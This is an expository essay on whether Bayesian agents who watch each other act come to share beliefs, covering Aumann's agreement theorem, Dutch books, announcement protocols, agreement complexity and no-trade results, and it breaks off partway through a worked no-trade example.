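# Do Two Bayesian Agents That Watch Each Other Act Come to Share Beliefs About the World?

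## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In decision theory and economics, a Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every way the world might be, revises those probabilities by a fixed rule when it gets evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected value, judged by its own values. Its probabilities before it takes a piece of evidence into account are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. Two such agents can often see what each other does, such as what the other buys, bets on or avoids, but not what the other thinks. Economists, game theorists and statisticians have studied for decades when watching each other's actions leads two agents to the same beliefs. Their results differ, partly because "the same beliefs" can mean several things.

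In a short online argument, a defender of frequentist statistics, which defines probability as an event's long-run frequency over many independent trials, complained that people can observe only behaviour, not beliefs, and that behaviour comes from beliefs and values together. Someone asked to do a simple sum will give the right answer, but under threat of torture will give whatever answer the torturer wants, even though their belief about the sum hasn't changed. The critic likened belief and behaviour to the position and momentum of a quantum wave packet, which no one can observe independently at the same time.

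A Bayesian replied that this is less of a problem than it seems. If two agents maximise expected utility in a rich environment and have fairly simple utility functions (the numbers that represent how much an agent values each outcome), each will notice that the other doesn't throw away money or other resources that help with almost any goal. Each will conclude that the other bases its choices on something like probabilities, and will start using those choices as evidence about the world, even while unsure how to separate the other's beliefs from its values. The commenter added that anyone who thinks the two sets of beliefs won't converge should give a good example. When someone objected that people don't have simple utility functions, the commenter answered that the argument was, in principle, about two AIs, but that it should survive a decent amount of noise, since a respected thinker's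 belief in something is some evidence for it.

The commenter conflates the weak claim that each agent treats the other's actions as evidence with the strong claim that their beliefs converge. An agent can learn a great deal from another and still hold different beliefs. The commenter challenged doubters to refute the strong claim but never argued for it.

### An urn and two bettors

Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether an urn will hold mostly red or mostly blue balls, then fills it with two-thirds of that colour and one-third of the other. Agents A and B know this procedure but not the result of the toss, so each starts with probability 1/2 that the urn is mostly red. They have a common prior, which is a single probability distribution that each agent updates on what it has seen to form its beliefs. Each agent then draws a ball, looks at it alone and puts it back. The ball's colour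 is a private signal, meaning evidence that only one agent sees, and it matches the majority colour with probability 2/3.

Bayes' rule fixes how far the ball should move them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known. The rule is easier to use with odds: multiply the old odds on H by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. A draws red. A mostly red urn yields a red ball with probability 2/3 and a mostly blue one with probability 1/3, so A's odds on "mostly red" go from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. B draws blue and goes to 1:2, a probability of 1/3.

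A bank offers each agent an even-money bet of $1 on either colour, with a ten-cent charge for playing. A chooses first, and the other agent can see the choice. Suppose both agents care only about money and value every dollar equally. To find the expected utility of an action, an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. For A, betting on red is worth 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $1 − $0.10, or about 23 cents. Betting on blue would lose about 43 cents on average, and sitting out is worth nothing, so A bets on red.

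B can work out that A would have bet on blue after drawing a blue ball, so B knows from A's bet on red that A drew a red one. B multiplies its odds of 1:2 by 2 to get 1:1, which moves its probability from 1/3 to 1/2. B would have bet on blue before seeing A's bet, but now either bet loses ten cents on average, so B sits out. A can then infer that B drew blue, because with a red ball B would have had odds of 4:1, a probability of 4/5, and would have bet on red. A's probability therefore drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Both agents have reached the probability they would have reached by showing each other the balls, although each only saw what the other did.

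| A's ball | B's ball | Prior probability of these balls and a mostly red urn | Prior probability of these balls and a mostly blue urn | Probability of "mostly red" given both balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 4/18 | 1/18 | 4/5 |
| red | blue | 2/18 | 2/18 | 1/2 |
| blue | red | 2/18 | 2/18 | 1/2 |
| blue | blue | 1/18 | 4/18 | 1/5 |

Watching each other act can make the agents disagree before they finally agree. Suppose both had drawn red. Before any betting, both are at 2/3. When A bets, B treats the bet as evidence, as the weak claim predicts, and moves to 4/5, while A stays at 2/3. B's own bet on red then raises A to 4/5 too, because A can tell that B would have sat out if B hadn't drawn red. If the bank shuts before B's turn, they still disagree.

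Neither agent has to do this arithmetic consciously. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, a post on how such a mind might work inside, notes that under the usual definition, an agent only has to act as though it had gone through every possible state, updated each probability and averaged the utilities. An agent that sees only the other's actions could hardly apply a stricter definition.

### Who knows what

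The table's four rows and two urns give eight possible states. An information partition divides these states into cells, such that the agent knows only which cell contains the true state. A's partition has one cell for the four states in which A's ball is red and another for the four in which it is blue. B's partition divides the same eight states by the colour of B's ball. A's bet splits each of B's cells in half. After seeing A bet on red, B, who holds a blue ball, is left with the two states in the table's second row. These have equal prior probability, so B's probability is 1/2.

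Common knowledge is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the idea in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann defined it in terms of partitions in 1976. His definition uses the finest division of the states in which every cell is made up of whole cells from each agent's partition. An event is common knowledge when the cell of that division containing the true state lies entirely inside the event. Before the betting, the division has a single cell holding all eight states, so nothing about either ball is common knowledge. After A's public bet, it has two cells, one for each colour of A's ball, so the colour of A's ball is common knowledge.

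The urn example shows why the endless "and so on" is needed. Suppose B watches A's bet through a window that A doesn't know about. Both agents now know the colour of A's ball, but A doesn't know that B knows. A thinks B's probability must be 1/3 or 2/3, so A is certain that B will bet one way or the other. When B sits out instead, A can't update by Bayes' rule, because that would mean dividing by the zero probability A had given to B sitting out.

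### What the absence of Dutch books tells an observer

The commenter's reply leaned on the idea of a Dutch book: a set of bets, each acceptable to whoever takes it, that together lose money whatever happens. *Cooking the Dutch Books*, an informal account of the theorems, defines a fair bet as one whose cost equals its expected value, so that an agent with probability q in some event will pay qS for a bet returning S if the event occurs. Suppose B would pay 60 cents for a dollar on "mostly red" and 50 cents for a dollar on "mostly blue". A bookmaker sells B both bets. B pays $1.10, collects $1 whatever the urn holds, and is down ten cents for certain. (If the two prices came to less than a dollar, the bookmaker would buy from B instead.)

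If an agent's prices all come from a single probability distribution, no finite collection of bets at those prices can lose the agent money in every state. Each bet has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, so any finite collection of them does too, but a collection that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain.

Bayes' rule has a similar defence, with the bets spread over time. Suppose B plans to raise the probability that the urn is mostly red to 80 per cent after drawing a red ball, instead of the 2/3 that Bayes' rule gives. Before the draw, the bookmaker pays B $2 for a bet that returns $3 if the urn is mostly red. The bet is cancelled and the $2 refunded if B draws a blue ball. B thinks the price is fair, since 2/3 of $3 is $2. If the ball is red, B will be willing to buy the same bet back for $2.40. The two $3 payments cancel, and B has lost 40 cents.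 To profit from a blue ball as well, the bookmaker also gets B to bet 20 cents at even money, before the draw, that the ball will be red. B then loses 20 cents whichever colour is drawn.

An agent that nobody can exploit in this way is therefore acting as if it had probabilities and updated them properly, and a watcher may reasonably infer as much. But this inference falls well short of the strong claim, because the theorems concern one agent at a time. Before the betting, A at 2/3 and B at 1/3 are each safe from any bookmaker who deals with only one of them. So when B sees that A can't be Dutch-booked, B learns only that A has odds of some kind. In the urn example, B could tell whether those odds rest on anything B ought to take seriously only by knowing A's prior, the quality of A's signal and what A wanted.

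### When the observer doesn't know what the other wants

Of those three, the critic was worried about what A wants. *The Bayesian Mindset*, an introduction to making decisions using probabilities and values, gives the example of travel insurance that costs $10 and refunds a $500 fare. At a 1 per cent chance of needing it, the policy is worth $5 and the traveller should decline it. A neighbour who sees the traveller buy it can't tell from the purchase alone whether the traveller puts the chance at 2 per cent or more, or puts it at 1 per cent but would mind losing the fare at least twice as much as its price suggests.

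A model in *Social cognition* can be used to measure how much this matters. A vending machine has two buttons. Button *a* delivers a bagel 90 per cent of the time and a cookie otherwise, while button *b* delivers a cookie 90 per cent of the time and a bagel otherwise. Sally knows this, and she chooses each button in proportion to how likely it is to deliver what she wants. When she wants a cookie, she therefore presses *b* 90 per cent of the time. If an observer knows how the machine works but starts with no idea what Sally wants, then after seeing her press *b*, the observer will assign a 90 per cent probability to her wanting a cookie.

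In the reverse case, Sally knows which button is which, but the observer doesn't and thinks the two wirings equally likely. If the observer is sure she wants a cookie, seeing her press *b* makes it 90 per cent likely that *b* is the cookie button. If the observer is only 70 per cent sure, the probability rises from 50 to 66 per cent. If the observer thinks she is equally likely to want a cookie or a bagel, it stays at exactly 50 per cent, although the observer does learn that probably either she wants a cookie and *b* gives cookies, or she wants a bagel and *b* gives bagels.

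The critic has a genuine case, but it depends on an exact balance in the observer's view of what Sally wants. Any lean makes her action evidence about the machine, and a stronger lean makes it better evidence. This is presumably why the reply included a requirement of fairly simple utility functions and used examples of resources that nearly any agent would want. Under those assumptions, the weak claim looks safe.

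### Four things that could converge

The strong claim depends on what is supposed to converge. It could be the agents' actions, but these can match even when their beliefs differ. In the case where both drew red, A's probability was 2/3 and B's was 4/5, yet both bet on red, so someone who saw only their bets could not tell that their beliefs differed. People who share a belief can also act differently. Two people can both put the chance of rain at 30 per cent, and only one of them may take an umbrella.

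Betting odds, the prices at which an agent will accept small bets, give more information than a single yes-or-no wager, but they still mix belief with value. They measure the agent's risk-neutral probability for each state, which is its belief in that state multiplied by the value it places on an extra dollar there, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Two agents with different beliefs can therefore quote the same price.

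Agents can also be compared by their forecasts of future observations. An agent with probability p that the urn is mostly red expects the next ball to be red with probability (1 + p)/3, which is 5/9 for an agent at 2/3 and 1/2 for an agent at 1/2. Two agents who agree on the next ball therefore agree about the urn, but agreement on forecasts doesn't imply agreement on everything else in general. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the example of a biased die. One agent models the rolls as the product of an unknown bias in the die, while another models only the rolls and the complicated correlations between them. Both make the same predictions, so no number of further rolls will favour one model over the other, even though only the first agent has beliefs about the bias.

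Agreement about hidden facts like that bias is the most demanding of the four, but it matters in practice. As *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* also points out, what people value is mostly hidden. Someone wants their spouse to be happy, not merely to look happy. Two agents whose forecasts agree on every visible sign could still differ about the thing they care about. The post reports that in practice minds mostly seem to settle on similar hidden variables. A reader objected that the comparison is skewed if those minds speak the same language and grew up in the same culture, since remote peoples have plenty of words with no easy translation. The objection seems fair, and it applies more strongly to agents that have even less in common.

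The best-known answer to the commenter's challenge is that agents converge because they share a prior. Aumann proved that agents with a common prior cannot hold different posteriors for an event once those posteriors are common knowledge. Another answer is that agents converge because they can't be exploited. The argument is that if their odds differed, an outsider could make a sure profit by trading with both. A more modest view is that only their actions converge, and that agents can behave the same way indefinitely while holding quite different beliefs. Finally, some results support the answer that agents need not converge at all. Two faultless Bayesians may watch each other forever without agreeing if they have different priors, can't work out each other's values, or have something to gain from misleading each other.

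## Agents who start from the same prior

The best case for convergence is a theorem that Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two agents have a common prior and their posteriors are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal, even if the agents have seen quite different evidence and neither knows what the other saw. Aumann assumed a common prior, and whether agents ought to share one is a separate dispute.

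The proof relies on a fact about averages. If a third of the pupils in every class of a school are left-handed, then a third of the whole school is left-handed. If every pupil also belongs to exactly one sports team, then half of every team can't be left-handed, because that would make half of the school left-handed. The classes and the teams correspond to the two agents' partitions, and the proportion of left-handers in a class or team corresponds to a posterior.

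For the proof itself, let P be the cell that contains the true state in the division Aumann used to define common knowledge, so that whatever is common knowledge holds throughout P. Agent 1's cells P₁, P₂ and so on fill P without overlapping. So if it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for an event E is q₁, agent 1 must have that same posterior in every one of those cells. With p as the common prior, this means that

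p(E ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁ × p(Pⱼ) for every j,

where E ∩ Pⱼ is the set of states that belong to both E and Pⱼ. Adding these equations together gives p(E ∩ P) = q₁ × p(P), so q₁ = p(E | P). Agent 2's cells fill P as well, and the same sum gives q₂ = p(E | P). The two posteriors are therefore equal.

Agents with the same prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Agent 1's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, agent 2's are {a, b, c} and {d}, the event is {a, d}, and the true state is a. Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But agent 2 can't rule out state c, in which agent 1 wouldn't know whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1, so the posteriors aren't common knowledge.

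Full common knowledge is a demanding assumption, but approximate versions of the theorem hold without it. Some researchers replace knowledge with p-belief, which means assigning something a probability of at least p. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) presents Aumann's theorem as the special case in which p is 1. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved in 1989 that when agents have common p-belief about their posteriors, the gap between those posteriors has an upper limit that shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) gives a similar limit for agents who have only approximate common knowledge of the ranges in which their posteriors lie.

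### Talking until they agree

The theorem assumes common knowledge and doesn't explain how agents would get it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that two agents can get it by talking, if they have a common prior and there are finitely many possible states. The agents take turns announcing their current posteriors for an event. After each announcement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different posterior. After finitely many turns, the posteriors stop changing and are equal.

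In one example, nine states, numbered 1 to 9, are equally likely. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Agent 2's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4}. The true state is 1, so agent 1 knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and agent 2 knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| Speaker | Announcement | States ruled out | What the speaker would have announced there | States left |
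|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 4 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | none | – | 1 to 3 |

Agent 1 first announces 1/3, because one of its three possible states belongs to the event. It would have announced the same number in {4, 5, 6} but 0 in {7, 8, 9}, so its announcement rules out states 7, 8 and 9. Agent 2 then announces 1/2, because two of its four possible states belong to the event. In state 5 or 6, agent 2 would have narrowed the possible states to {5, 6} and announced 0, so its announcement rules out those two states. Agent 1 then repeats 1/3. In state 4, agent 1 would have started with {4, 5, 6}, ruled out 5 and 6 on hearing 1/2, and announced 1. Agent 2 can therefore rule out state 4, which leaves {1, 2, 3} and a posterior of 1/3.

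Both agents already knew each other's probabilities before either spoke. Agent 1 could tell that agent 2 was at 1/2, and agent 2 could tell that agent 1 was at 1/3, because agent 1 would be at 1/3 in either of the cells that agent 2 thought possible. The first two announcements, 1/3 and 1/2, ruled out only states that both agents had already ruled out privately. But the announcements made it common knowledge that those states were ruled out, and without that, agent 2 could have learned nothing from hearing 1/3 again.

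In general, an announcement either splits some of the listener's cells or leaves them all unchanged, and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits. Once both agents have spoken without splitting a cell, each agent's posterior is common knowledge, so the posteriors are equal by Aumann's theorem.

Reaching that point can take several rounds, because an agent can't tell from the other's posterior alone how much evidence it is based on. Aumann imagined a coin of unknown bias, with every bias initially equally likely. An agent who has seen one head and an agent who has seen three heads and a tail both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If both agents know that each has seen one toss, and they announce 2/3 and 1/3, they can infer that the tosses were one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2 at once. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may have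 to keep revising and announcing.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two agents can each repeat a different probability for any number of turns before one of them suddenly changes. The 2023 paper proves that any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of a conversation between perfect Bayesians with a common prior, as long as nobody contradicts a speaker who has just announced 0 or 1. In one example, the agents announce 1/4 four times in a row and then both switch to 3/4. So someone reading a transcript can't infer from a stretch of disagreement that either agent is irrational, or from a stretch of agreement that the conversation is over.

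### When an action announces a belief

Agents who only watch each other can do just as well if their actions give away their exact posteriors. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), a mathematical account of how agents learn from one another, describes a case in which they do. Suppose an agent has to pick a number a between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (a − S)², where S is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with posterior b expects to receive

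1 − b(1 − a)² − (1 − b)a² = 1 − b(1 − b) − (a − b)².

The agent's choice affects only the last term, which is zero when a = b. The agent therefore picks its own posterior, so anyone who sees the action learns the belief. If the urn bettors who both drew red had faced this payoff instead of the bank's bet, they would have picked 2/3 and 4/5, then agreed in the next round.

The same work contains a second argument for convergence, credited to Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv. An agent who has seen the other's number can copy it in the next round, so its expected payoff in that round must be at least as high as the other's in this one. Payoffs can't exceed 1, so the two agents' expected payoffs rise towards the same limit. In that limit each would do equally well by copying the other, but only one number maximises an agent's expected payoff, so both must be picking it.

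This argument assumes that each agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff in each round, without considering what the other will learn from its choice. It also requires a range of actions as finely graded as the agents' beliefs, and a choice between betting on red and betting on blue is too coarse.

### Agreeing without pooling what they know

Two agents can agree while leaving much of their combined information unused. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each agent sees a different one, and both announce their probability that the coins match. Whatever an agent sees, the other coin matches it with probability 1/2, so both announce 1/2. Each would announce 1/2 however the coins landed, so the announcements rule nothing out, and the agents will go on saying 1/2 forever. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have known whether the coins matched. Watching each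 other act wouldn't help either, because both would always decline an even-money bet on a match with the bank's ten-cent charge.

An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's 1982 paper, explains that such cases are rare in a technical sense. In the reviewer's example, two agents each roll a fair die in private. Each puts the chance of a match at 1/6 whatever it rolls, so announcing that probability reveals nothing. But if the dice are slightly uneven, with a different probability for each face, ranging from 16.4 to 17.0 per cent, an agent's probability of a match depends on its roll, and announcing it reveals the roll. Ideal agents can therefore learn each other's rolls, but only because they can read an announcement to a tenth of a percentage point. A little noise in the announcement, or in an action that stands in for it, would hide the rolls again.

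*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2011) gives a condition under which agreement always pools the agents' information. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the agents' signals are independent given the answer. If the agents end up with the same posterior, by whatever process, that posterior is the one they would have had if each had seen all the signals. The urn example meets this condition because, given the majority colour, one agent's ball provides no information about the other's. The coin example doesn't, because given that the coins match, seeing one reveals the other.

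In the proof, each signal's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. These weights add when the signals are independent given the answer. A red ball from the urn has weight log 2 and a blue one −log 2, so one of each cancels out and leaves the bettors' probability at 1/2. If Z is the sum of all the weights, the pooled posterior is 1/(1 + e^(−Z)), which increases with Z.

Whenever the agents would settle on a particular posterior B, an agent that knows B and its own weight still expects the pooled posterior to equal B on average, because otherwise its own posterior wouldn't be B. Across these cases, then, each agent's weight is uncorrelated with the pooled posterior, and so is the sum of the weights, Z. But the pooled posterior always rises with Z, so the two can be uncorrelated only if Z doesn't vary. The pooled posterior is therefore the same in all these cases, and since it averages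 B, it must equal B.

This can fail when agents don't know whether their evidence overlaps. In another example from the review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a coin lands one way 90 per cent of the time, and the agents think it equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it twice. Each agent sees one flip at random and knows which flip it was, but doesn't know which one the other agent saw. Both see heads, so both put the probability that the coin favours heads at 90 per cent. When one of them announces this, the other moves to about 94 per cent, and after hearing that number the first speaker does too. Both then stay at that number. So agents who already agree may still learn from each other. If they compared notes, they would move to 99 per cent if they had seen different flips, and return to 90 per cent if they had seen the same one.

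Mossel and colleagues also proved a weaker result for agents whose beliefs are merely uncorrelated given the answer. If such agents agree, their chance of settling on the wrong answer falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the group, so the result gives little assurance for a group of two.

### How long agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two agents with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) announcements for their posteriors to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as judged by that prior. This bound holds however much the agents know. For example, they need at most 64 announcements to come within 0.25 of each other with probability 0.75. Aaronson, a computer scientist, had set out to show that honest, rational people disagree because reaching agreement could take longer than a lifetime.

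The number of large disagreements is limited because each one raises the average of the squared posterior, taken over the common prior. When agent 1 announces x, agent 2's next posterior y will be x on average, so the average of y² exceeds x² by the average of (y − x)². If y differs from x by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square therefore rises by more than δε². The same happens when agent 2 announces and agent 1 replies. Since the average square can't exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

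When two Bayesians with a common prior take turns stating their estimates, each should expect the other's next estimate to equal, on average, the one she has just given. Aaronson credits this result to Robin Hanson. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90. She should expect Bob's next number to be 90 on average. It might be 85 or 95, but she can't predict whether it will be higher or lower than hers. People who argue with each other don't expect the other person's views to move this way.

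An exact probability may have many digits, so Aaronson also devised a version with two-bit messages. The agents imagine an onlooker who has the same prior and hears everything they say, but has no private signal. At each turn, the speaker announces only whether its posterior is well above the onlooker's, well below it or close to it. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), so for a fixed δ the agents exchange order 1/ε² bits. When agents announce their full posteriors instead, some conversations take nearly 1/ε² messages. In an example Aaronson constructed, every announcement removes one disagreement and creates another of the same size, although a better protocol needs only two messages. The best lower bound Aaronson could prove for protocols in general was of order log(1/ε).

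Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication, though. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by requiring less of the agents, who don't need a prior at all. In its setting, a person and a machine-learning model, such as a doctor and a diagnostic program, discuss a new case every day and then learn the outcome. Each has to be calibrated, which means that when it forecasts 70 per cent, the event happens 70 per cent of the time. This must also hold on just the days when the other's last forecast was, say, 40 per cent. Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy the condition automatically, but a fairly simple algorithm can come close, whatever the other party does.

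That is enough to recover Aaronson's bound. Given enough days, the two agents' forecasts come within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days, and the forecasts become more accurate as the agents talk.

Collina and colleagues also have a version for agents who exchange only actions. Each party names the action it considers best for the person's goals, which both know. They stop when each regards the other's choice as within ε of the best. At that point they agree on what to do, but their beliefs may still differ. The exchange takes at most 1/(δε) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, however many outcomes are possible, and a similar bound holds for a single conversation between two Bayesians with a common prior. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) applies the same approach to networks of agents. It again uses conditions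 that Bayesians would meet but that are much easier to satisfy than full Bayesian reasoning.

Agents that agree quickly may still usually be wrong. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) generalises the two-coin problem. Two agents each receive a random digit from 0 to 9 and are rewarded for naming the last digit of the sum, with a tiny bonus if the correct answer is 0. An agent that knows only its own digit thinks all ten answers are equally likely, so both agents name 0 immediately and never change their minds. They are right one time in ten, but would be right every time if they told each other their digits. In other games, the agents agree early, then disagree, and reach lasting agreement only after a number of rounds proportional to the number of different observations each could have made.

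Bedaywi and colleagues propose designing the conversation around the decision instead of around agreement. If some short exchange would lead to a good decision, their algorithm can efficiently find an exchange that leads to a decision nearly as good. This exchange may be much longer than the shortest possible one, but its length doesn't grow with the number of possible observations.

### What the agents must know about each other

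Aaronson concluded that attention should return to where differences in priors come from, since neither talking nor computing seemed to be the main obstacle to agreement. In 2014 the philosopher Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified another possible source of disagreement. Aumann's proof needs more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that they update it by Bayes' rule and only on truths, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Lederman showed that if any one of these further assumptions is relaxed, two agents with the same prior and common knowledge of each other's posteriors can still disagree.

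In the simplest example there are six states and two agents, Evens and Odds, who assess the probability of the event {2, 4, 6}. Evens gives every state a prior probability of 1/6 and learns whether the true state is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Odds learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and has a prior that depends on the state. In states 1 to 3 this prior is the same as Evens's, but in states 4 to 6 it gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the others. Evens's posterior is 1/2 in every state. Odds's posterior is always 1/3, because the event covers one of three equally likely states in {1, 2, 3}, and 2/9 out of a total probability of 6/9 in {4, 5, 6}. If the true state is 1, the two agents have the same prior and common knowledge of both posteriors, but Evens's posterior is 1/2 and Odds's is 1/3.

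Suppose instead that Odds had Evens's prior in every state and this was common knowledge. In {4, 5, 6}, Odds would announce 2/3, so an announcement of 1/3 would rule those states out. Evens would still say 1/2, which would rule out state 3, where Evens would now say 0. Odds would be left with {1, 2} and would move to 1/2. In Lederman's version this elimination of states never starts, although the agents' ignorance is slight. In state 1, both of them know they have the same prior. But Odds can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens would think Odds might have the other prior.

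Lederman shows that agents with common knowledge that they share some prior could still disagree, because they also need common knowledge of which prior it is. If they have that, and the other three assumptions hold, the theorem holds too. This version is slightly stronger than Aumann's, since the agents don't have to know what they don't know, as they do when their information takes the form of a partition.

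Aumann had anticipated a related worry about how the agents come to know each other's partitions. He answered that a full description of a state already includes how each person got their information, so treating the partitions as common knowledge requires no extra assumption. That answer doesn't extend to priors. The description can also include each agent's prior, but the prior may then vary from state to state, as Odds's does, and the averaging proof fails because there is no single p to add up.

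The bettors at the urn had none of these problems, because both knew how the urn was filled and each knew that the other knew. Two strangers who can see only each other's actions have no such shared knowledge, so they would have to infer each other's priors from the same actions they hope to learn from.

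## Why ruling out arbitrage equalises odds but not beliefs

The threat of losing money might still lead such strangers to agree. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance. A will sell a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and B will buy one for 70 cents. An outsider who buys from A and sells to B keeps ten cents whatever the weather, because if it rains, the $1 from A covers the $1 owed to B. A sure profit from trading at odds that other people accept is called arbitrage.

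A and B each expect to gain ten cents. If it rains, A loses 40 cents and B gains 30. If it stays dry, A gains 60 cents and B loses 70. Together they lose ten cents either way, but neither is certain to lose alone, and neither has broken any rule that the ordinary Dutch book argument supports. A has no obvious reason to care about B's losses. An outsider can exploit any group that includes someone who accepts all odds, but this gives the other members a reason to bet with that person, not to adopt that person's beliefs.

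But A could have sold the ticket directly to B for 65 cents, which would have left each of them five cents better off than trading with the outsider did. Self-interest therefore gives agents a reason to keep trading with each other until no outsider can exploit them.

### When no bet suits everyone

If neither agent has a private signal, there is a bet that both want whenever their odds differ. With private signals, an agent's odds depend on what it has seen, so the relevant bets are ones both agents would want whatever they had seen. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short proof that such a bet exists exactly when the agents' posteriors could not have come from a common prior.

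In Lederman's example, Evens and Odds have posteriors of 1/2 and 1/3 for the event {2, 4, 6} in every state. If Evens pays Odds 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if that event occurs, Evens expects to gain ten cents and Odds almost seven, and these expectations are common knowledge. So no single prior over the six states could produce both agents' posteriors.

The proof is geometric. With three possible states, each probability distribution is a point in a triangle, and with more states it is a point in a higher-dimensional version of the triangle. Agent 1 has one possible posterior for each cell of its partition. A prior is an average of posteriors, weighted by the probability of each cell, so the priors that fit agent 1 are all the weighted averages of its possible posteriors. These priors fill a convex region with flat sides. Agent 2's priors fill another such region, and a common prior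 is a point in both.

If the regions don't meet, a straight line, or a plane in higher dimensions, can pass between them. In symbols, there is a list of payoffs g, one for each state, and a number c such that

x₁ · g > c > x₂ · g

for every prior x₁ in agent 1's region and every x₂ in agent 2's. Here x · g is the expected value of g under x. Subtracting c from every payoff leaves a bet f with x₁ · f > 0 > x₂ · f. Agent 1 takes f and agent 2 takes the other side. The inequalities hold throughout both regions, including at their corners, which are the agents' posteriors. Both therefore expect to gain, whatever signals they have received.

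If the regions do meet, let p be a point in both. If agent 1 always expected to gain from a bet, averaging those expectations as Aumann did would show that the bet has a positive expected value for agent 1 under p. If agent 2 always expected to gain from the other side, that same value would have to be negative, so the two agents cannot both always expect to gain from the same bet. Samet extends the argument to any number of agents, with side payments that sum to zero.

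In *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Morris (2020) traces the result to his 1991 thesis, published in 1994, and to a 1990 argument by Nau and McCardle that contained it implicitly. Yossi Feinberg found it independently and published it in 2000. Morris also restates it for an outsider who has a prior but no private signal. The outsider can expect to profit from bets that the agents consider fair, unless all the agents' posteriors could have come from the outsider's prior.

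A common prior in this sense need not be anyone's actual prior. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and agent 2's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. Agent 1 starts with probability 1/6 for each of states 1, 2 and 3 and 1/4 for each of states 4 and 5, while agent 2 starts with 1/5 for every state. Once they have their signals, each thinks the states in its own cell are equally likely, just as if both had started with 1/5 for every state, so no bet will suit both. Before the signals arrived, agent 1 would have paid up to 50 cents for a ticket paying $1 if the state was 4 or 5, and agent 2 would have sold one for anything over 40 cents.

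Chen, Lehrer and colleagues (2015), in *Agreeing to agree and Dutch books*, consider bets on a single event E. After the agents receive their signals, an outsider offers them contracts that depend on whether E occurs. The outsider has a Dutch book if these contracts make a profit in every state. If there are finitely many states and no agent can tell from its signal whether E occurred, a Dutch book exists exactly when no common prior could make it common knowledge that the agents assign E the same probability. So without a Dutch book, agreement about E is possible, but the agents' actual beliefs about it may still differ.

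### Why agents with private signals refuse to bet

Economists had already proved that agents with a common prior won't bet with each other. The best-known version is the no-trade theorem of Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. Its traders don't seek risk, and they have already traded until no further exchange could help one of them without hurting another. They then receive private signals. They may start with different probabilities for the facts that affect their wealth, such as the weather, but they agree on how likely each signal is given those facts. Under these conditions, if it is common knowledge that every trader is willing to make some further trade, no trader expects to gain from it.

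To see why, suppose someone did strictly gain from an exchange. Before the signals arrived, the traders could have agreed to make that exchange whenever it would be common knowledge that all of them were willing. This agreement would have helped one trader and hurt nobody, so the earlier round of trading would have been unfinished after all.

In Milgrom and Stokey's example, two agents can bet $1 at even money on whether the outcome is 1 or 2, with agent 1 betting on outcome 1. A number x from 1 to 5 gives evidence about the outcome, and both agents start with the following probabilities.

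| x | With outcome 1 | With outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

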